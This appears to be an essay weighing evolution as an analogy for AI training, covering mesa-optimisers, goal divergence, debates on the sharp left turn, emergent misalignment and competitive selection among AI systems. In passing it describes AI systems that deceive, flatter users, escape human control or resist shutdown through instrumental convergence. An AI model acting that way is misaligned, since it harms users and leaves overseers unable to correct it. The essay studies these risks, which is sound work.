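| **What proposes changes** | Mutation and recombination, without regard to usefulness | The slope of the loss for each parameter | A language model that reads earlier programs and their scores | A model of how the world works |
| **What one step teaches** | A few bits per generation | A small correction to every parameter | A score for each program, plus the results of any experiments | Whatever the planner can infer, even from one test |
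| **Whether the objective is fixed** | The score is always reproduction, but the ranking of types can change | Developers fix the loss and can change it between stages | The evaluator is usually fixed | The planner can reconsider its aims |
| **Whether it accepts a present loss for a predicted gain** | No | No | The model can plan within an edit, but the score decides what survives | Yes |

The language-model column needs one qualification, because a database that preserves variety may keep a low-scoring program for being unusual. The engineers who wrote that rule expected variety to be useful later, so the rule reflects a little of their foresight, but it does not predict which unusual program will lead to something good.

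### Planners that selection built

Natural selection produced people, who can plan, although it cannot plan itself. In each generation, animals that predicted the results of their actions a little better were better at feeding themselves, avoiding enemies and raising children. These benefits arrived within a lifetime, so selection could favour the brains that provided them. The resulting brains can also plan for events centuries away, even though those events played no part in their evolution.

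Evan Hubinger and colleagues named this kind of relationship in 2019. They call the outer search the base optimiser and its selection criterion the base objective. If the base optimiser produces something that also searches for ways to achieve an objective, they call that product a mesa-optimiser and its goal the mesa-objective. In evolution, natural selection is the base optimiser and reproductive fitness is the base objective. A person planning a career is a mesa-optimiser, whose mesa-objective might be money, status or their family's happiness.

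The base optimiser scores only what its product does, so it cannot select between goals that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose engineers train a robot in mazes where every exit is green. A robot that looks for exits will get the same score as one that looks for green objects. In a maze with a red exit and a green chair, the first robot will go to the exit and the second to the chair.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a mesa-optimiser to search through options and compare them against an objective it represents internally. An insect that moves towards light behaves as if it had a goal, but that isn't enough to meet the definition, because it may get where it needs to go without considering any alternatives.

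Many capable systems plan ahead for some decisions and rely on habits for others. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* argues that most human thinking consists of habits and rules of thumb, because searching through consequences takes time and effort. People plan a journey or a chess move, but seldom calculate whether to pull a hand away from a fire. On this view, selection has already checked most of the consequences.

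Gradient descent uses only the current slope of the loss, but a language model trained by it can compare several plans in writing before choosing one. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, performs at most about 500 calculations in sequence to produce each token (a word or part of a word). It can carry out longer chains of reasoning by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Reasoning models have done this at much greater length since late 2024.

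The limits of the outer process therefore do not limit its products in the same way, but they do affect which products it can reach. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines an engineer who has just invented a brain that can reason about consequences. The engineer would give it reproductive fitness as an explicit goal and let it work out how to achieve that goal. Selection instead left people with separate desires for food, sex and much else, because those desires already worked and no small mutation could have installed the concept of fitness in a brain. The engineer's version might also have failed at first, since early humans knew too little to work out which actions would increase their fitness.

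### Goals that come apart

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as a warning about AI. According to Lawfare's account of their book, they expect training for success to produce systems that behave as though they want things, as a chess program does when it defends its queen. They also expect developers to have trouble controlling which goals those systems pursue.

Soares gave the main example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors ate well because they liked sweet and fatty food, which was nutritious and hard to get. Technology then produced Oreos and Doritos. Once people had more options, the small difference between what they pursued and what had helped them reproduce became large. Likewise, an AI system that is helpful today might be pursuing something that coincides with helpfulness only until the system becomes more powerful.

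In *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates two claims that critics often conflate. The first is that people do not optimise their genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. This is hard to deny, since otherwise far more men would donate to sperm banks. The second is that the future would not be very good if AI systems valued goodness only in the way that people value genetic fitness. Soares expects more disagreement about the second claim.

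To get from evolution to a catastrophe, the argument needs at least three steps:

- A search that scores only results can produce a planner whose goals differ from the search's own measure. Human evolution is a clear example.
- Gradient descent is likely to do the same. Evolution makes this plausible, but the two processes differ in ways that could matter.
- Developers will not find and correct the differences in time. Evolution provides almost no evidence about this, because selection never inspects a brain or tries to correct its goals.

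The book argues for the last step separately. Some problems may appear only after an AI system has reflected on its goals, learned a great deal more or built other AI systems.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the argument more broadly, as the claim that we can tell little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that selection or training produced it. Evolution does not support so general a claim. A biologist who had never seen a modern city could predict that the people there would like food, fear injury and care about their children. Predicting artificial sweeteners would have been much harder. An unpredicted preference is more dangerous if it resembles indifference to one's children than if it resembles a taste for sweeteners.

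### Whether evolution trained people at all

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison. He argues that evolution shaped how people learn, while their values come largely from learning during their own lives. Human evolution therefore has two levels. Selection adjusts genes once per generation. Between adjustments, each brain learns from scratch, and death then erases most of what it has learned.

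If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. If each brain update carries as much information as a step of evolution, and only a ten-thousandth of what people learn passes to the next generation through culture, culture would still accumulate knowledge roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

Pope uses this to argue that human abilities grew so suddenly because culture began to preserve learning that had always been lost when people died. Some researchers cite this growth as a precedent for the "sharp left turn" they expect in AI, in which its abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. But AI developers do not discard billions of steps of learning for every step they keep, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

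Pope also answers the junk-food example by arguing that ancestral and modern people are the results of different training runs, because each brain learned in its own surroundings. Comparing them therefore shows that the same learning process can produce different results from different experiences, rather than that one trained system behaves differently in a new environment.

This is a strong objection to some uses of the analogy, because people don't inherit considered opinions about things like contraception. It is weaker for tastes. Babies like sweetness before they have ever eaten a biscuit, and the genes behind that liking spread before factories existed. Selection built this reward system under conditions that have since changed. In machine learning terms, this is more like a developer choosing a poor reward than a network misapplying what it had learned.

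Pope's account of lost learning is also oversimplified. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, including songbirds that learn songs from adults. Some culture therefore existed before humans evolved, although human culture accumulates far more than any other animal's.

Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, has suggested a way to combine the two positions. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes the thought experiment, in which an intelligent designer called Ev sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. The gap between Ev's intentions and what people do grows because nobody is there to correct it.

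The comparison with evolution is poor if developers keep checking and retraining a system, and better if the system learns and acts for a long time without supervision. Pope argues that AI could still advance very fast if AI systems help with AI research or seek out their own training data. Pope considers the second riskier, because feedback could shift a system's values away from those its developers intended. Pope expects both to be more manageable than the human case, since developers can experiment on early versions.

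### Whether humans are a success

Jacob Cannell accepts that selection is an optimiser and people are its products, but draws the opposite lesson. There are about eight billion people, compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. His *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that by any reasonable count of gene copies, humans did more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape. If intelligence usually led animals to act against the spread of their genes, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that had stopped reproducing, but we have found none.

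Cannell adds that it doesn't matter whether people think about fitness, because humans have done very well by that measure without having it as a goal. Our desires for sex, children and status kept working together well enough as intelligence grew.

One reply from commenters under the essay is that selection does not act on the total number of copies. A gene that helps its carriers can spread even if every copy makes the whole species reproduce less, as with selfishness in the earlier table. Selection therefore did not favour a large population, and people pass up many opportunities to make their own genes more common.

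Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species, so such destructive genes eventually disappear along with their carriers. They do, but selection among species is far too slow and weak to make population size evolution's main objective. Other commenters expect selection to correct low birth rates, because people who want more children will leave more descendants. This may happen over many generations, but that is too late for anyone who needs a powerful planner to have the right goals now.

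Cannell's argument still shows that a product can have different goals from the process that made it without causing a disaster by that process's measure. Human goals overlapped with reproduction enough for the population to grow enormously. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning establishes that goals can diverge, but not how much damage the divergence will do.

The missing ruins are weak evidence on that point. As far as we know, only one species on Earth has developed advanced technology, so there has been only one trial. Anyone observing such a trial must also belong to a species that has survived so far, as Cannell acknowledges. People have had reliable contraception and advanced technology for only a few generations.

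### Breeding instead of wild selection

Developers choose what their systems learn from, so selective breeding may be a closer comparison than natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that dog breeders also choose the conditions and decide which animals reproduce. Over more than ten thousand years with humans, dogs have evolved smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and most modern breeds rarely attack people without provocation.

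The essay does not conclude that breeding guarantees safety. A superintelligent dog might prefer ideal owners it designed itself to the humans it has. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares can add that breeders observe dogs in roughly the conditions they will live in, whereas no developer can safely test what an AI system would do if it could actually overpower everyone.

Both sides agree that gradient descent is more precise than breeding or wild selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* presents this as encouraging, because a genome has no room for a detailed concept of what humans want from a dog, whereas language models already represent such concepts well, and training can connect them to behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares find it worrying. They argue that a small genome could not hold a complete guide to deceiving people, so it was simpler for selection to make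 some people genuinely friendly. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate patterns, so it may never need that simpler solution.

Neither argument establishes what training will do. A system that can store a good concept may not act on it, and training may still produce a simple pattern in a system that can store many. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gradient descent also has some bias towards simplicity.

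Direct experiments on AI models are more informative than the analogy with evolution. In 2025 researchers reported emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Such narrow training does not usually change a person's whole character. The finding supports the claim that training can affect goals in ways developers do not expect, without relying on the analogy.

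But researchers noticed the effect and found a partial remedy. In inoculation prompting, they explicitly ask for the bad behaviour in the training instructions, which makes the model less likely to learn it as a general habit. Natural selection cannot detect a side effect and change its method. However, these results concern problems that were visible in tests, and do not show whether developers would notice a goal that affects behaviour only when a system has much more power.

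### Whether AI systems will evolve to be selfish

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also argues from evolution, but about competition between AI systems rather than the training of a single system. AI systems meet the basic conditions for selection because they vary, some sell better than others, and developers copy their features. Hendrycks therefore expects competition to favour systems that protect themselves and gather resources.

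In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that the conditions hold but think this establishes too little, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical biological cases, variation is blind and traits pass from parent to offspring in small steps. AI developers, by contrast, predict the effects of their changes, borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a system completely. They can also select for obedience, as farmers did with cattle, and fierce competition between breeders does not make cows aggressive.

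The quality of the result then depends on what buyers reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* gives the example of assistants that agree with a user's delusions because training also rewards them for being pleasant. A company whose assistant flatters people may take customers from a more honest rival. Foresight helps only if the people who have it also control the choice and want the right thing.

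Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If superintelligent AI systems escaped human control and reproduced by themselves, selection could favour the most aggressive ones, much as it acts on feral animals.

### Lessons that carry over

Any search that accepts or rejects changes by their present score treats equally scoring changes alike, even if one leads to great improvements and the other to a dead end. It therefore preserves what will be useful later only if the present score happens to favour it. For example, when developers train a network on one task and then only on another, it often loses much of its skill at the first, because the loss function for the second task doesn't measure performance on the first. Similarly, selection for perfect DNA copying would take no account of a later change in climate.

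Local search can still find good solutions, though how well it does depends on its landscape. Most simulated climbs on the landscape for trimethoprim resistance reached a high peak, and gradient descent has produced systems far more capable than any their designers could have written by hand.

An objective also need not include the survival of whatever pursues it. The consumers that harvested their food to extinction were following a clear ranking. Likewise, a training loss does not measure whether the network will remain useful. Developers can return to a saved copy after a bad run, as Lenski's group can thaw an earlier generation, but a wild population has no saved copy to return to.

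The second lesson does not automatically apply to planners, because even a planner that does not value survival for its own sake can predict that being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich distinguish this argument, known as instrumental convergence, from arguments about natural selection, since it applies even to a system that never evolved. Selection's failure to preserve species is therefore no reason to expect an AI system to accept being shut down.

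The mathematics of fitness valleys does not apply to other optimisers either. In evolution, the width of a valley matters more than its depth, because a line of descendants has to survive in it until the next mutation. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network, so no competitors can displace it while its loss is high. Whether it crosses a ridge of high loss depends on the size and noise of its steps. A language model that rewrites half a program at once may skip the worse intermediate versions that make up the valley.

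Claims about a planner's goals need separate evidence for each way of building planners. Biologists cannot rerun human evolution with a different reward for sweetness, but AI developers can train many copies of a network with different rewards, test them in conditions unlike those in training, and see which differences in reward lead to different goals.
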